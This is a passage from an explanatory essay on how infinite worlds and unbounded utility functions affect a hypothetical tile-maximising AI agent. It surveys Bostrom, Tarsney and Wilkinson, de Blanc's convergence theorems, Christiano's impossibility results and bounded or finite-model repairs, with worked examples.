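Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed amount ε above zero, it contains infinitely many things with a value of at least ε and infinitely many with a value of −ε or lower. The fixed amount matters because infinitely many values can have a finite sum if they shrink fast enough, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … does. The net goal described earlier, whole tiles minus broken ones, gives each whole tile a value of 1 and each broken tile a value of −1, so a universe with infinitely many of each meets the definition. If the goal counts only whole tiles, that universe meets only the positive half of the definition.

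He then divides theories that add up value into four components, and each has a counterpart in an agent's specification.

| Component | What it specifies | Default setting | Counterpart in a tile maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value rule | Which things have value, and how much | Varies (pleasure and pain, for example) | Each tile counts as 1 |
| Domain rule | Which part of the world to include | The entire cosmos | Tiles anywhere, at any time |
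| Aggregation rule | How to combine the values | The cardinal sum | The plain count |
| Selection rule | How to choose an act | Any act with the highest expected value | The search for the highest expected count |

The tie comes from the combination of the last three rules. The domain rule includes tiles that the agent cannot affect, the aggregation rule makes infinity plus any finite number the same infinity, and so the selection rule compares infinity with infinity. Changing the value rule doesn't help, because a universe with infinitely many tiles presumably has infinitely many paperclips and staples too. Maximising an average, such as tiles per planet, doesn't help either, because a finite number of new tiles leaves the average unchanged.

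A repair therefore has to change one of the other three rules. Overtaking and related methods replace the aggregation rule. Bostrom treats discounting as a change to the domain rule, and points out that it would have to apply to distance as well as time, so a tile would count for less the further away it was. He wants any repair to break the tie without distorting other decisions or abandoning the idea that made adding up attractive. Some philosophers require a theory to give sensible advice in every conceivable case, while others require it only in the cases we are likely to meet. The default settings fail even the weaker test, because anyone making a real decision should give an infinite world some probability.

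### What a program does with a tie

Bostrom's selection rule permits any act with the highest expected value, so when all acts tie, it permits all of them, including standing still, building factories and smashing tiles. The argument therefore doesn't show that the agent would stop, although the word "paralysis" suggests it. Bostrom doesn't discuss how a machine would choose among tied acts, so the behaviour described next is inferred from how software compares numbers.

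A program commonly finds the best option by going down a list, keeping the best one so far, and replacing it only when a later option scores strictly higher. If every score is infinite, no later option replaces the first, so the program carries out whichever option is listed first. That might be "do nothing" or "launch the probes", depending on the list.

A program could also break ties at random. It might well build a factory if it picks a complete plan and sticks to it, but if it chooses again at every step, it will almost never finish anything complicated. With ten options at each step, the chance of following one particular twenty-step plan is 1 in 10^20.

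The designers could also give the agent a secondary goal that applies only to ties, such as preferring the option that uses less energy. This would rarely matter in a finite universe, but in an infinite one it would decide everything, and the agent might switch itself off. If the secondary goal were to have more tiles nearby, the agent would expand much as before. The secondary goal has to be a separate rule because subtracting an energy penalty from an infinite total leaves it unchanged, just as adding a tile does. Bostrom's published extended decision rule breaks ties in a similar way, using finite values to choose between acts that tie on infinite ones.

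A net goal may produce an error instead. In standard computer arithmetic, infinity equals infinity, but infinity minus infinity gives "not a number", and any test of whether this is greater than something else is false. A search that accepts an option only if it beats the best so far could reach the end of the list without accepting any. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) draw the corresponding distinction in ethics in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. Depending on whether we allow infinite expectations, simple addition either makes the options equally good or fails to compare them.

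None of this happens unless the designers let the agent reason about infinite totals. A planner that considers only the next thousand years and the nearest thousand light years always calculates a finite total, even if the real universe is infinite. The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares described earlier is also finite.

A finite horizon affects what the agent does. In the earlier example, k days of building machines allow an output of k tiles a day. With a deadline 1,000 days away, the best plan is to build for 500 days. An agent that replans every day, always looking 1,000 days ahead, builds for about 1,000 days before it makes a tile.

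Large finite totals can also cause ties, because standard 64-bit floating-point numbers keep only about 16 significant digits. If the agent stores a background of 10^30 tiles in this format, adding fewer than about 70 trillion tiles leaves the stored total unchanged. Designers could avoid this by having the agent keep a separate count of the tiles it adds, which is also one of the repairs proposed for the infinite case.

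### Counting only the tiles the agent adds

Bostrom calls this repair the causal approach. It changes the domain rule so that an agent evaluates only the effects of its actions. He imagines an endless line of people with values of …, 1, −1, 1, −1, … and someone who can raise one person's value from 1 to 2. The total is undefined either way, but the change is clearly an improvement of 1.

For a tile maximiser, the goal becomes "tiles I add", which is different from "tiles I make". The agent adds a tile when another factory makes one only because the agent supplied the clay. It adds nothing if it makes a tile where someone else would have made one anyway.

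Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss a principle that makes the idea precise, called Sum of Differences. At each location, subtract the value under one option from the value under the other, and then add up the differences. If the sum is positive whatever order we add them in, the first option is better. For example, compare these two rows of shelves:

- A: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- B: 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …

The differences are −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …, which add up to 1, so A is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson find that almost every proposal for extending additive theories to infinite worlds agrees with this principle.

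They use a similar method when the agent is uncertain. For each location and each number of tiles it might hold, they take the difference between the two options' probabilities, multiply it by the number of tiles, and add up the results. Suppose a coin toss determines what each option produces:

- Option A: 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 1, … if heads, and 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … if tails.
- Option B: 2, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, … if heads, and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … if tails.

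From the fourth shelf on, both options give each shelf a one-half chance of holding a tile, so these shelves cancel out. The expected number of tiles on the first three shelves is 3 for A and 2 for B, so A is better, even though the coin flip determines whether infinitely many tiles exist.

Under these principles, the agent can ignore any part of the universe where its choice doesn't change the probabilities. It goes back to comparing finite numbers of tiles and launches its probes as before. Bostrom sees some tension in a theory that tells people to do good even when doing so doesn't improve the world as a whole. This tension matters less for a machine, because its designers can choose a goal that measures changes.

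More seriously, the agent can't be certain its effects are finite. The limits on its reach described earlier depend on relativity and current cosmology, and a reasonable agent would give some probability to these theories being wrong. Any chance of adding infinitely many tiles makes the expected number added infinite, so all options with such a chance tie, as they did when the agent counted the total. If the agent might also destroy infinitely many tiles, the expectation is undefined.

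Bostrom considers telling the agent to count only effects inside its future light cone (the region that a signal leaving now could reach). He rejects this because the agent would have to ignore effects outside the cone even if it thought faster-than-light influence quite likely. The restriction also wouldn't be enough, because some cosmologies allow infinitely many effects within the light cone, such as one in which an infinite space goes through endless cycles. He concludes that the causal approach, used on its own, fails in our actual situation.

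Schwitzgebel thinks the effects of our actions may continue forever after the heat death of the universe. He considers a possible solution: treat the distant effects of two actions as identical in expectation and subtract them from both sides of the comparison. He rejects it because, he argues, applying ordinary algebra to infinite series leads to absurdities.

Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that our choices may determine which objects form by chance after the heat death, but argue that we have no evidence that makes any particular event then more likely under one option than another. Their method also avoids the step that Schwitzgebel objects to, which is subtracting one infinite total from another. They instead take the difference at each location, where both numbers are finite, and find that nearly all the differences are zero.

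This seems a good answer to Schwitzgebel as long as the probabilities match exactly. If one option raised the chance of a tile by 1 in 10^100 at each of infinitely many locations, the differences would add up to infinity. Tarsney and Wilkinson acknowledge that this could happen if, for example, our descendants learned to create new universes, because anything that helps humanity survive would then slightly raise the chance of infinitely many lives.

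Infinite effects don't always leave the options tied or unranked. Suppose a machine will either put one tile on every shelf in an endless row or leave them all empty, and the agent can raise the machine's chance of working from 50% to 51%. This adds 0.01 expected tiles to every shelf, so the differences sum to infinity in any order and the higher chance is better.

In a slightly harder case, the machine has a 5% chance of putting two tiles on every shelf, a 5% chance of putting one on each, and a 90% chance of leaving them all empty. The agent can change the first two chances to 5.1% and 4.9%. This is clearly an improvement, but each shelf contributes one term of +0.002 and another of −0.001, and the sum over infinitely many shelves depends on the order in which the terms are added. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring every shelf from a baseline of one tile, which makes the negative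 terms zero and the positive ones 0.001, so the sum is infinite in any order. Tarsney and Wilkinson still think some choices with infinite effects may have no ranking.

### Leaving infinite worlds out

The other repair changes the selection rule. One version ignores very unlikely possibilities, but Bostrom doubts that any cut-off would work. A cut-off low enough to include the risk of an accident at a particular nuclear reactor would also include an infinite universe, which is more likely. A simpler version, which he calls "infinity shades", ignores every world with infinite value, however probable. The agent calculates expected utility as if the universe were certainly finite, so its totals are finite and its options no longer tie.

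His Research Council case shows how infinity shades can lead to a bad decision. A council can fund one of two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to explore a theory that implies an infinite world, and the Cambridge group a theory that implies a finite one. Funding a correct theory does more good than funding a false one, and on ordinary grounds the Oxford application is slightly stronger. But a council wearing infinity shades ignores infinite worlds, the only ones where Oxford's theory could be true, so it funds Cambridge.

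Now suppose a tile maximiser has to decide which physics to fund. It gives Oxford's theory a probability of 80% and Cambridge's 20%. Either grant adds 10^12 tiles if the theory is correct, through better manufacturing, and 10^11 if it is false, through useful by-products. The expected numbers of added tiles are:

- Oxford: 0.8 × 10^12 + 0.2 × 10^11 = 8.2 × 10^11
- Cambridge: 0.2 × 10^12 + 0.8 × 10^11 = 2.8 × 10^11

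An agent that counts added tiles in all worlds therefore funds Oxford. If it considers only finite worlds, Oxford's theory is false in all of them and Cambridge's is true, so the figures become 10^11 for Oxford and 10^12 for Cambridge. It would then fund Cambridge even if it were 99.99% sure that Oxford was right. The numbers are invented, but the same distortion would affect any decision whose results depend on whether the universe is infinite.

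Combining the two repairs reduces the problem. The agent counts only the tiles it adds, and ignores only the possibility that it adds or destroys infinitely many. It can then take Oxford's theory seriously, because an infinite universe doesn't by itself make the effects of a grant infinite. Bostrom thinks this combination distorts fewer decisions, since we are less likely to cause infinite value than to live in a world that contains it, but he still considers it ad hoc. Such an agent would, for instance, see no value in research that might lead to an endless supply of tiles, because it would ignore the cases where the research succeeded.

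Some people respond by denying that infinite worlds are possible. Grilo (2022), in *Why I am happy to reject the possibility of infinite worlds*, argues that they imply nonsensical claims and have no supporting evidence or intuitive appeal. These may be reasons to give infinite worlds a low probability, but only a probability of zero would remove the tie.

### Whether designers can declare the goal finite

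Infinite values also cause trouble for individuals, most famously in Pascal's wager, which holds that any chance of an eternity in heaven is worth any finite sacrifice. Bostrom thinks an individual can answer this easily. Someone who declines the wager may simply not value heaven infinitely, and rationality doesn't require her to. People whose ethics adds up value can't give the same answer. If each of infinitely many lives is worth at least some fixed positive amount, the total is infinite, and they can't deny this without giving up adding.

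A reader commenting on the essay *on infinite ethics* makes a similar point about individuals. Standard derivations of expected utility theory, such as Leonard Savage's, conclude that a consistent agent acts as if it assigned ordinary numbers to states of the universe. But they assume that no outcome is so good that every chance of it, however small, beats a sure thing. An agent that maximises the plain count prefers any chance of infinitely many tiles to ten tiles for certain. This violates the assumption, so the derivations don't apply to that agent.

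A programmed counting goal seems at first to raise the same problem as ethics. If the designers define utility as the number of tiles, an infinite number of tiles has infinite utility, and the agent can't decide to care about them less. But the designers, unlike a moral theorist, can choose another formula without being wrong about value, because they aren't trying to discover how much tiles are really worth.

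Giving an infinite world a finite utility doesn't by itself let an agent improve it. Bostrom notes that if each extra unit of value counts for less than the one before, an infinite world can have a finite value, but nobody can change that value. For example, if n tiles have a utility of n/(n + 1), infinitely many have a utility of 1. A world with infinitely many tiles beyond the agent's reach then has a utility of 1 whatever the agent does.

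Uncertainty changes the result. Let p be the probability that infinitely many tiles exist whatever the agent does, and N the number that would exist otherwise. The expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × N/(N + 1)

which increases with N as long as p is below 1. The agent would act on the chance that the universe is finite, and would make as many tiles as it could. This agent no longer values each tile equally, so its designers would have replaced the counting goal instead of repairing it.

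### Every History

*Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, 2006) gives a separate argument for paralysis, based on two claims from physics rather than the arithmetic of infinite totals. The first is that inflation produces regions of space that are infinite from the inside, and that we live in one of them. The second is that quantum mechanics allows only finitely many distinct histories in any finite region over a finite time, because histories that are too similar interfere with each other and don't count as separate alternatives. With infinitely many independent finite regions, every history occurs infinitely often unless it breaks a strict law, such as the conservation of energy, because each has some chance of occurring in any given region.

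The paper discusses a case very close to the tile maximiser. A donor gives money to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation charity, to increase the number of goldfinches in the world. If there are already infinitely many goldfinches, this is impossible. The paper suggests that the donor might be satisfied with adding some goldfinches without removing any, or with having more "around here". Goals that concern a particular person or place are unaffected. A father still has reason to comfort his own crying daughter, although infinitely many girls exactly like her are crying elsewhere.

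Goals that depend on uniqueness are more vulnerable. Knobe and colleagues mention an art collector who values a painting because nothing else like it exists, even though infinitely many copies exist. We can extend the point to an agent that wants as many different tile designs as possible. If their physics is right, there are only finitely many designs below any given size, and all of them already exist. The agent can't add to that total, and a better way of comparing infinities wouldn't help because the total is finite.

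Knutzen, in *Every History*, extends the argument by combining the claim that every physically possible finite history occurs with the claim that nothing we do affects which histories occur. Suppose you can help someone called Ayumi, and two thirds of the people just like you help the people just like her. If you help, Ayumi is better off, but Knutzen argues that the proportion stays at two thirds because the laws of physics determine it. In his view, your choice only settles which of the many similar histories you are in.

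His argument rests on several assumptions that are open to question. It requires that matter fill infinite space fairly evenly, and that nothing prevent histories from being identical until a decision and then diverging. Knutzen sees no reason to expect that any possible histories are missing, and adds that the argument would still work if only 95% of possible histories occurred. The argument also covers only finite histories, so it doesn't deal with actions whose effects go on for ever. Space may also be finite. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* mentions that Olum, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, had earlier said that physicists can contrive models of inflation in which the universe is finite.

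Even if the physics is right, a fixed pattern makes all options equally good only if all that matters is which histories occur and how often. Hamkins and Montero relied on a similar idea in their football team example, and Lauwers and Vallentyne rejected it. Under Sum of Differences, a world with an extra tile at one location is better than the same world without it, whatever the overall pattern.

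Knutzen is willing to assume that some rule of this kind works. He then asks why a theory that gives no special weight to our location should care what happens in our particular history. He answers that principles about promoting value should apply "around here", an area that could include everything we can affect. He thinks it more likely that the argument contains a mistake than that we have no reason to help people in need, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

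For a tile maximiser, the wording of the goal matters more than this question about reasons. If the program ranks its options by how many tiles it adds, it will keep making them without needing another reason to prefer its own region. If its goal depends only on the overall pattern, the tie remains, and the program has no conviction about the importance of tiles to weigh against the argument.

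## Unbounded counts under uncertainty: results from 2007 onwards

An agent that counts only the tiles it adds can ignore an infinite background, but its calculations can still break down. Even if the agent is certain that every possible universe holds a finite number of tiles, the expected count is infinite when very large numbers are probable enough, and the agent's options tie as before.

The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble, a version of the coin-tossing bet described earlier. For every n, a ticket has 1 chance in 2^n of winning 2^n tiles, so each possible prize adds one tile to the expected winnings and the sum is infinite. The actual prize is always finite and usually small. Half of all tickets win two tiles, and only one in 512 wins more than a thousand. But an agent that maximises the expected count would give up any finite number of tiles for a ticket, or even for a one-in-a-billion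 chance of a ticket.

Suppose the agent already holds a ticket and learns that the ticket has won 1,024 tiles. A new ticket has an infinite expected value, so the agent would give up its winnings and another million tiles for one. It would do the same whatever the first ticket had won, and it knows this before it looks, so it seems that it should give up a million tiles to exchange one unopened ticket for another exactly like it. This step uses the sure-thing principle, under which an agent should choose now whatever it would choose under every possible answer to some question. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a 2021 paper by Russell and Isaacs for the view that such principles, or the usual arguments for them, rule out maximising the expected value of an unbounded total.

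### Why a simplicity prior leads to such gambles

Whether an agent with sensible beliefs would ever face a St Petersburg gamble depends on its prior. A well-known choice is a simplicity prior, which treats each hypothesis about the world as a computer program and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, uses a prior of this kind to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

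Under this prior, the number of tiles in a hypothesis can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an online note marked as work in progress, gives an argument that we can adapt to tiles. Consider a program that replays everything the agent has observed so far and then creates n² tiles. The instructions and the stored observations take some fixed number of bits, C, and writing down n takes about log₂ n more. The program's weight is therefore about 2^−C/n, and its contribution to the expected count is

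2^−C/n × n² = 2^−C × n

| n | Bits needed to write n | Tiles | Weight, as a multiple of 2^−C | Contribution, as a multiple of 2^−C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 100 | 1/10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10^6 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 10^12 | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The contributions grow here, whereas in the St Petersburg gamble they stay the same size. The program also needs a few bits to mark where n ends, which slows the growth slightly but doesn't stop it. A large C makes every contribution smaller by the same factor, so the sum is still infinite. The agent can't rule these programs out by gathering evidence, because each one replays whatever the agent has seen.

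The designer could try a steeper prior, for example by numbering all programs and giving program i a weight of 2^−i. Adding ten bits to a program makes its number about a thousand times larger, so its weight falls far faster, and the contributions of the n² programs now shrink towards zero. But programs that create 2^(2^n) tiles are only slightly longer, and their contributions grow again for large n.

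### De Blanc's theorems

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that no prior of this general type avoids the problem. He describes an agent that sends a number to an unknown environment and gets a number back. We can think of the first number as an action and the second as how many tiles it produces. The agent has already tried finitely many inputs. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results, and it gives each of these a positive probability. The probabilities need not be computable, but there must be a program that takes the index of any hypothesis and calculates a positive lower bound on its probability.

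De Blanc's theorem concerns unbounded utility functions. Each outcome has a finite utility, but for any number, some outcome has a higher utility (or a lower one, if the function is unbounded below). For such a function, the expected utility of every untested input fails to converge. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

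His proof has three steps, given here for a count of tiles.

1. Choose an untested input and let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for it, leaving out programs that never finish. B is a relative of the Busy Beaver function, which grows too fast for any program to calculate. Whatever computable function we compare it with, B is larger infinitely often.
2. For each j, take the program that gives the output B(j) and convert it into a hypothesis that matches all the agent's past results and then yields at least B(j) tiles. The conversion is mechanical, so there is a computable function q such that the probability of this hypothesis is at least 1/q(j).
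3. Because q is computable, B(j) is at least as large as q(j) infinitely often. Each time, the hypothesis contributes at least 1/q(j) × B(j), which is at least one tile.

A sum cannot converge if infinitely many of its terms have an absolute value of one or more. The sum is infinite for a plain count, but it may be undefined for a net goal, which can have large positive and negative terms.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the argument to an agent that acts and receives a perception at every step, forever. A policy picks each action based on what has happened so far, and utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. De Blanc assumes that a program can calculate, from the beginning of some sequences, a minimum utility that holds for every possible continuation, and that these minimums have no upper limit. An agent whose goal is to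 maximise the number of finished tiles its camera records meets this assumption, because a million recorded tiles guarantee a utility of at least a million whatever happens next. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utility function is also unbounded below in the same sense, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The environments in this proof play back a fixed sequence of perceptions whatever the agent does, so they contribute the same amount to every policy. Cancelling them, as Tarsney and Wilkinson cancel distant tiles that are the same under every option, would not be enough, because other hypotheses depend on the agent's actions. "You will see n² tiles if you press the left button" is almost as simple as "you will see n² tiles", and so is the same hypothesis about the right button. If we add up the differences between the two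 actions one hypothesis at a time, we get ever larger positive and negative terms, and the sum does not converge.

De Blanc calls the reliance on perceptions perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. The 2009 theorem does not cover a goal that counts tiles in the outside world, but the programs that create n² tiles give that goal an infinite expectation too, at least under a simplicity prior.

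Changing the goal to something outside the agent's perceptions is one of four ways de Blanc lists to avoid the problem. Another is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as one that values a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that generates it. This value has no upper limit, but its expectation is finite under the steep prior mentioned above, which de Blanc uses as an illustration. This option doesn't help a tile maximiser, since counting is easy to compute. The other two are to consider fewer hypotheses and to use a bounded utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest approach.

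### Which hypotheses the agent can leave out

It is easy to find probabilities that give an unbounded count a finite expectation. Suppose the possible worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and world n has n tiles and probability 1/2^n. The number of tiles has no limit, but its expected value is two. One proposed counterexample to the 2007 theorem worked this way, using a convenient list of worlds whose probabilities shrank fast enough to keep the expectation finite.

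The counterexample failed because de Blanc's agent can't choose its list. It has to include every computable function that fits the results so far, and many of these agree with the convenient list on all tested inputs but differ from it elsewhere. One such hypothesis is that the laws of physics hold every day except next Tuesday, when n² tiles appear. This is absurd, but no observation made before Tuesday contradicts it. To get a finite expectation by shortening the list, the designers must assign zero probability to hypotheses that the evidence hasn't excluded. The agent could then never come to believe them, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

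A less drastic method keeps every hypothesis but divides its probability by the number of tiles it predicts. Each hypothesis then contributes no more than its original probability to the sum, so the sum is finite. But the agent has to run the program to find the number of tiles, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. By de Blanc's theorem, the agent would be relying on probabilities that have no computable lower bound.

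Readers of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post discussed below, debated a related idea called a leverage penalty, which assigns a very low probability to one agent's decision having enormous effects. One reply was that an enormous universe could consist of enormous numbers of people making ordinary decisions. A penalty on influence does not make such a universe improbable. It may therefore help an agent that counts the tiles it adds, but not one that counts all the tiles there are.

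### Contradictions without a utility function

The results so far assume that the agent calculates expected utilities. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano showed that unbounded goals conflict with simpler principles about preferences, which don't mention utility functions or expectations. He begins with three conditions.

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
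- Unbounded Utilities: there is an endless list of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. More exactly, the agent prefers a coin toss between the next outcome and some fixed poor outcome to having the present one for certain.
- Dominance: if a gamble leads to one of several smaller gambles, and we replace every one of these with something better, the whole gamble becomes better. This applies even if there are infinitely many of them.

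These principles can't all be true. Let the poor outcome be no tiles, and let the list be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Consider a gamble that gives nothing with probability 1/2, one tile with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, nine with probability 1/16, and so on. Now replace each result with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up, so that nothing becomes an even chance of one tile, one tile becomes an even chance of three, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new gamble is better than the old one.

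But it is the same gamble. The chance of one tile is half of 1/2, which is 1/4 as before, and the chance of three tiles is half of 1/4, which is 1/8. The chance of nothing is half the total probability, or 1/2. The agent must therefore prefer the gamble to itself, which violates Antisymmetry.

A tile maximiser that calculates expectations gives up Dominance here. Both descriptions of the gamble have an infinite expected count, so they tie, even though every replacement was an improvement. Christiano finds this unsatisfying, because such an agent wouldn't care about receiving an extra dollar in every possible outcome or about doubling the probability of all the good ones. He also thinks that realistic agents with unbounded goals should assign some probability to encountering a St Petersburg gamble, which would give every decision they make an infinite expectation.

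Ignoring small probabilities also breaks Dominance, even in finite cases. Suppose the agent disregards anything with a probability below 1 in 1,000. If it faces 2,000 equally likely situations and could have an extra tile in each, it disregards all of them and sees no benefit.

The conflict is worse for goals that are unbounded in both directions, such as whole tiles minus broken ones. Christiano shows that these conflict even with a weaker form of Dominance, which requires only that a mixture of gambles that are all better than some outcome be better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Consider a gamble with the following net results:

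| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net tiles | +1 | −3 | +9 | −27 | +81 | … |

If the outcomes are paired in order, the first pair contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, the second contributes 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16, and every later pair is also negative. The gamble is therefore a mixture of gambles that are each worse than nothing. If the +1 is instead left on its own and the rest are paired, the −3 and +9 contribute +3/8, the −27 and +81 contribute +27/32, and every later pair is also positive. The gamble is therefore also a mixture of gambles that are each better than nothing. By the weaker form of Dominance, it is both better and worse than nothing.

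Christiano later became more sympathetic to giving up Dominance, so he added a result that replaces it with the principle that an agent indifferent between some outcome and each of several gambles should also be indifferent between that outcome and any mixture of those gambles. With results of +1, −2, +4, −8 and so on, and the same probabilities as before, the results cancel exactly in pairs, starting with +1 and −2, so the gamble is worth nothing. But if we set the +1 aside, the remaining results also cancel in pairs, starting with −2 and +4, so the gamble is an even chance of one tile and an even chance of something worth nothing, which is better than nothing.

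He considers bounded preferences the easiest way out. For people committed to unbounded ones, he suggests giving up probabilities altogether as a description of uncertainty, which he admits is drastic. He notes that the argument is very similar to an earlier one by Beckstead and Thomas.

Several readers objected that the proofs require preferences over mixtures of infinitely many gambles. One argued that unbounded utilities are acceptable if extreme outcomes are improbable enough, since mixing finitely many well-behaved gambles never produces an infinite expectation. Christiano agreed that his proofs need infinite mixtures, but replied that his own beliefs about the number of happy people in the universe already resemble a St Petersburg gamble. De Blanc's theorems support this reply for any agent with a simplicity prior, since its beliefs are an infinite mixture. The theorems don't support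 it for an agent with more restricted beliefs, so the disagreement depends largely on which hypotheses a reasonable agent can exclude.

### Goals with no best option

An agent may also be unable to choose because every option is worse than some other, even if all the expected utilities are finite. The machine-building agent described earlier had this problem, since another day of building was always better. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example where this happens even when the utility is bounded. An agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step on which it presses. If it never presses, the reward is zero. The agent should press at some point, but pressing one step later is always better.

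Suppose a factory can run only once, and makes t tiles if an agent starts it on day t. An agent that every morning compares starting it today with starting it tomorrow will always wait for the extra tile, and so will never make any.

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from sums of rewards to more general goals, and prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The button example violates this condition because an agent that never presses has the same history for the first million steps as one that presses on the next step, but the first gets a reward of 0 and the second gets almost 1. Discounted rewards satisfy the condition because anything that happens late enough makes very little difference.

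In their setting, the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, so every continuous utility function is also bounded (a standard result). Their condition therefore also rules out infinite expectations, but only by excluding the plain count.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) relies on boundedness and continuity for a different purpose, in a model of evolving AI programs. If the programs' fitness settles at a single value, their expected utility settles too, provided that the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness. This result does not carry over directly to unbounded fitness without further assumptions. If utility has no lower limit, even a small chance of one catastrophic program could drive expected utility to minus infinity.

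An agent that can't reach the best value can aim to get close to it. If t tiles have a utility of t/(t + 1), the upper limit is 1, and an agent willing to fall short of that by one millionth would start the factory on day 999,999. A plain count has no finite upper limit, so the designers would have to choose a stopping point directly.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

A simple bounded version of the counting goal is

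U = N/(N + k)

where N is the number of tiles and k is a positive number that the designers choose. The utility starts at 0, reaches one half at k tiles, and approaches 1 as the number grows. More tiles are always better as long as the total is finite, but each one adds less than the one before.

Expected utility now lies between 0 and 1, whatever prior the agent uses. With k set at 1,000, the St Petersburg gamble has an expected utility of about 0.0095, the same as 9.6 tiles for certain, so the agent would rather have ten tiles than a ticket. The value of a ticket rises slowly with k, to about 19 tiles when k is a million and about 99 tiles when k is 10^30.

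As shown earlier, an agent with a goal of this kind acts only on the chance that the universe is finite, whether the probability of an infinite one is 1% or 99.99%. It behaves as if it were wearing Bostrom's "infinity shades". In the Research Council example, it would fund Cambridge, whose theory implies a finite world, even if it were almost certain that Oxford was right.

A similar distortion affects the choice between finite worlds. Suppose k is 10^30 and the agent can add 10^20 tiles. Adding them raises the utility by about 10^−10 in a universe with no other tiles, but by only about 10^−30 in one that already has 10^40. The agent would give the emptier universe 10^20 times as much weight in its decision, and would plan for that universe unless it was extremely improbable.

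The designers can avoid both distortions by defining N as the number of tiles the agent adds. An infinite or very large background then makes no difference, and any chance of adding infinitely many tiles contributes at most its own probability. This combination of a ceiling and Bostrom's causal approach seems the most practical of the repairs so far, although it doesn't guarantee that a best option exists. If the factory can run only once, there is still no best day to run it, because t/(t + k) rises with every day of waiting.

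The main objection is that the agent no longer maximises the number of tiles. It prefers k tiles for certain to an even chance of any larger number, because k tiles have a utility of one half, and half of a utility below 1 is less than that. The choice of k is also arbitrary, and a small k makes the agent very cautious while a large one leaves it willing to bet on remote possibilities. With k at 10^60, it would give up a guaranteed 10^30 tiles for one chance in 10^20 of getting 10^60.

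In the discussion of his post, Christiano quoted another writer's older reply to arguments for bounded utility: "The utility function is not up for grabs." That writer valued a longer life without any upper limit, and didn't see mathematical inconvenience as a reason to change this. The objection has some force for people, who can't simply decide what they care about, but much less for a tile maximiser, unless its designers themselves want tiles without limit.

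### Restricting the agent to finite models

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes defining AI agents using only finite sets, which he considers adequate for "our finite universe". He relies on the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold no more than 10^120 bits. This limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so a limit of 10^124 bits would remain valid for a trillion years. Hibbard adds that designers could choose a much larger limit, as long as it is finite.

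His agents model their environment with programs whose memory use is fixed before they run. The programs can make random choices, but every loop must have a set number of repetitions, and functions can't call themselves. Each agent picks the program that best combines short length with a high probability of producing the agent's history, and acts as if that program were true, instead of averaging over all such programs.

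Hibbard proves that an agent can find this program in finite time. A program that simply lists everything observed so far always fits. Any program longer than this list has too low a prior probability to beat it, so the agent needs to check only the finitely many programs that are no longer than the list. The search would take far too long in practice, and he offers it as a theoretical framework.

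This avoids de Blanc's theorems because the agent never adds up infinitely many hypotheses. It also gives the count an upper limit without changing the value of any tile below that limit. If each tile takes at least one bit to describe, a universe of 10^124 bits can hold at most 10^124 tiles. A St Petersburg gamble without the prizes above that number has an expected prize of only 411 tiles.

But Lloyd's figure applies only to the observable universe, and the whole universe may be much larger or infinite. A goal that counts tiles anywhere would need a model of what lies beyond the observable part. An agent that can't represent an infinite universe is in effect wearing "infinity shades", meaning that it ignores the possibility that the universe is infinite.

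Using a single model creates a separate risk. Suppose the most probable program predicts that a plan will add 10^12 tiles, and another program, almost as probable, predicts that it will destroy 10^20. Hibbard's agent would carry out the plan. He acknowledges that his method does not follow Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and he shows that the most probable program isn't always the true one. He also describes a version that sums over all finite programs. Each program has a memory limit, but no single limit applies to all of them, so an agent with a plain count would again face the hypotheses with n² tiles.

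Even with a single fixed limit, some decisions depend on where the designers set it. Consider a steeper gamble that offers a 1 in 2^n chance of winning 4^n tiles, again without the prizes above 10^124. The expected number of tiles won is about 10^62, and half of this comes from the largest prize, which has a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10^61. If the designers had used the present limit of 10^120 instead of allowing for a trillion years of growth, the agent would value the same gamble at about 1/64 of that amount.

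## Replacing the count with a measure

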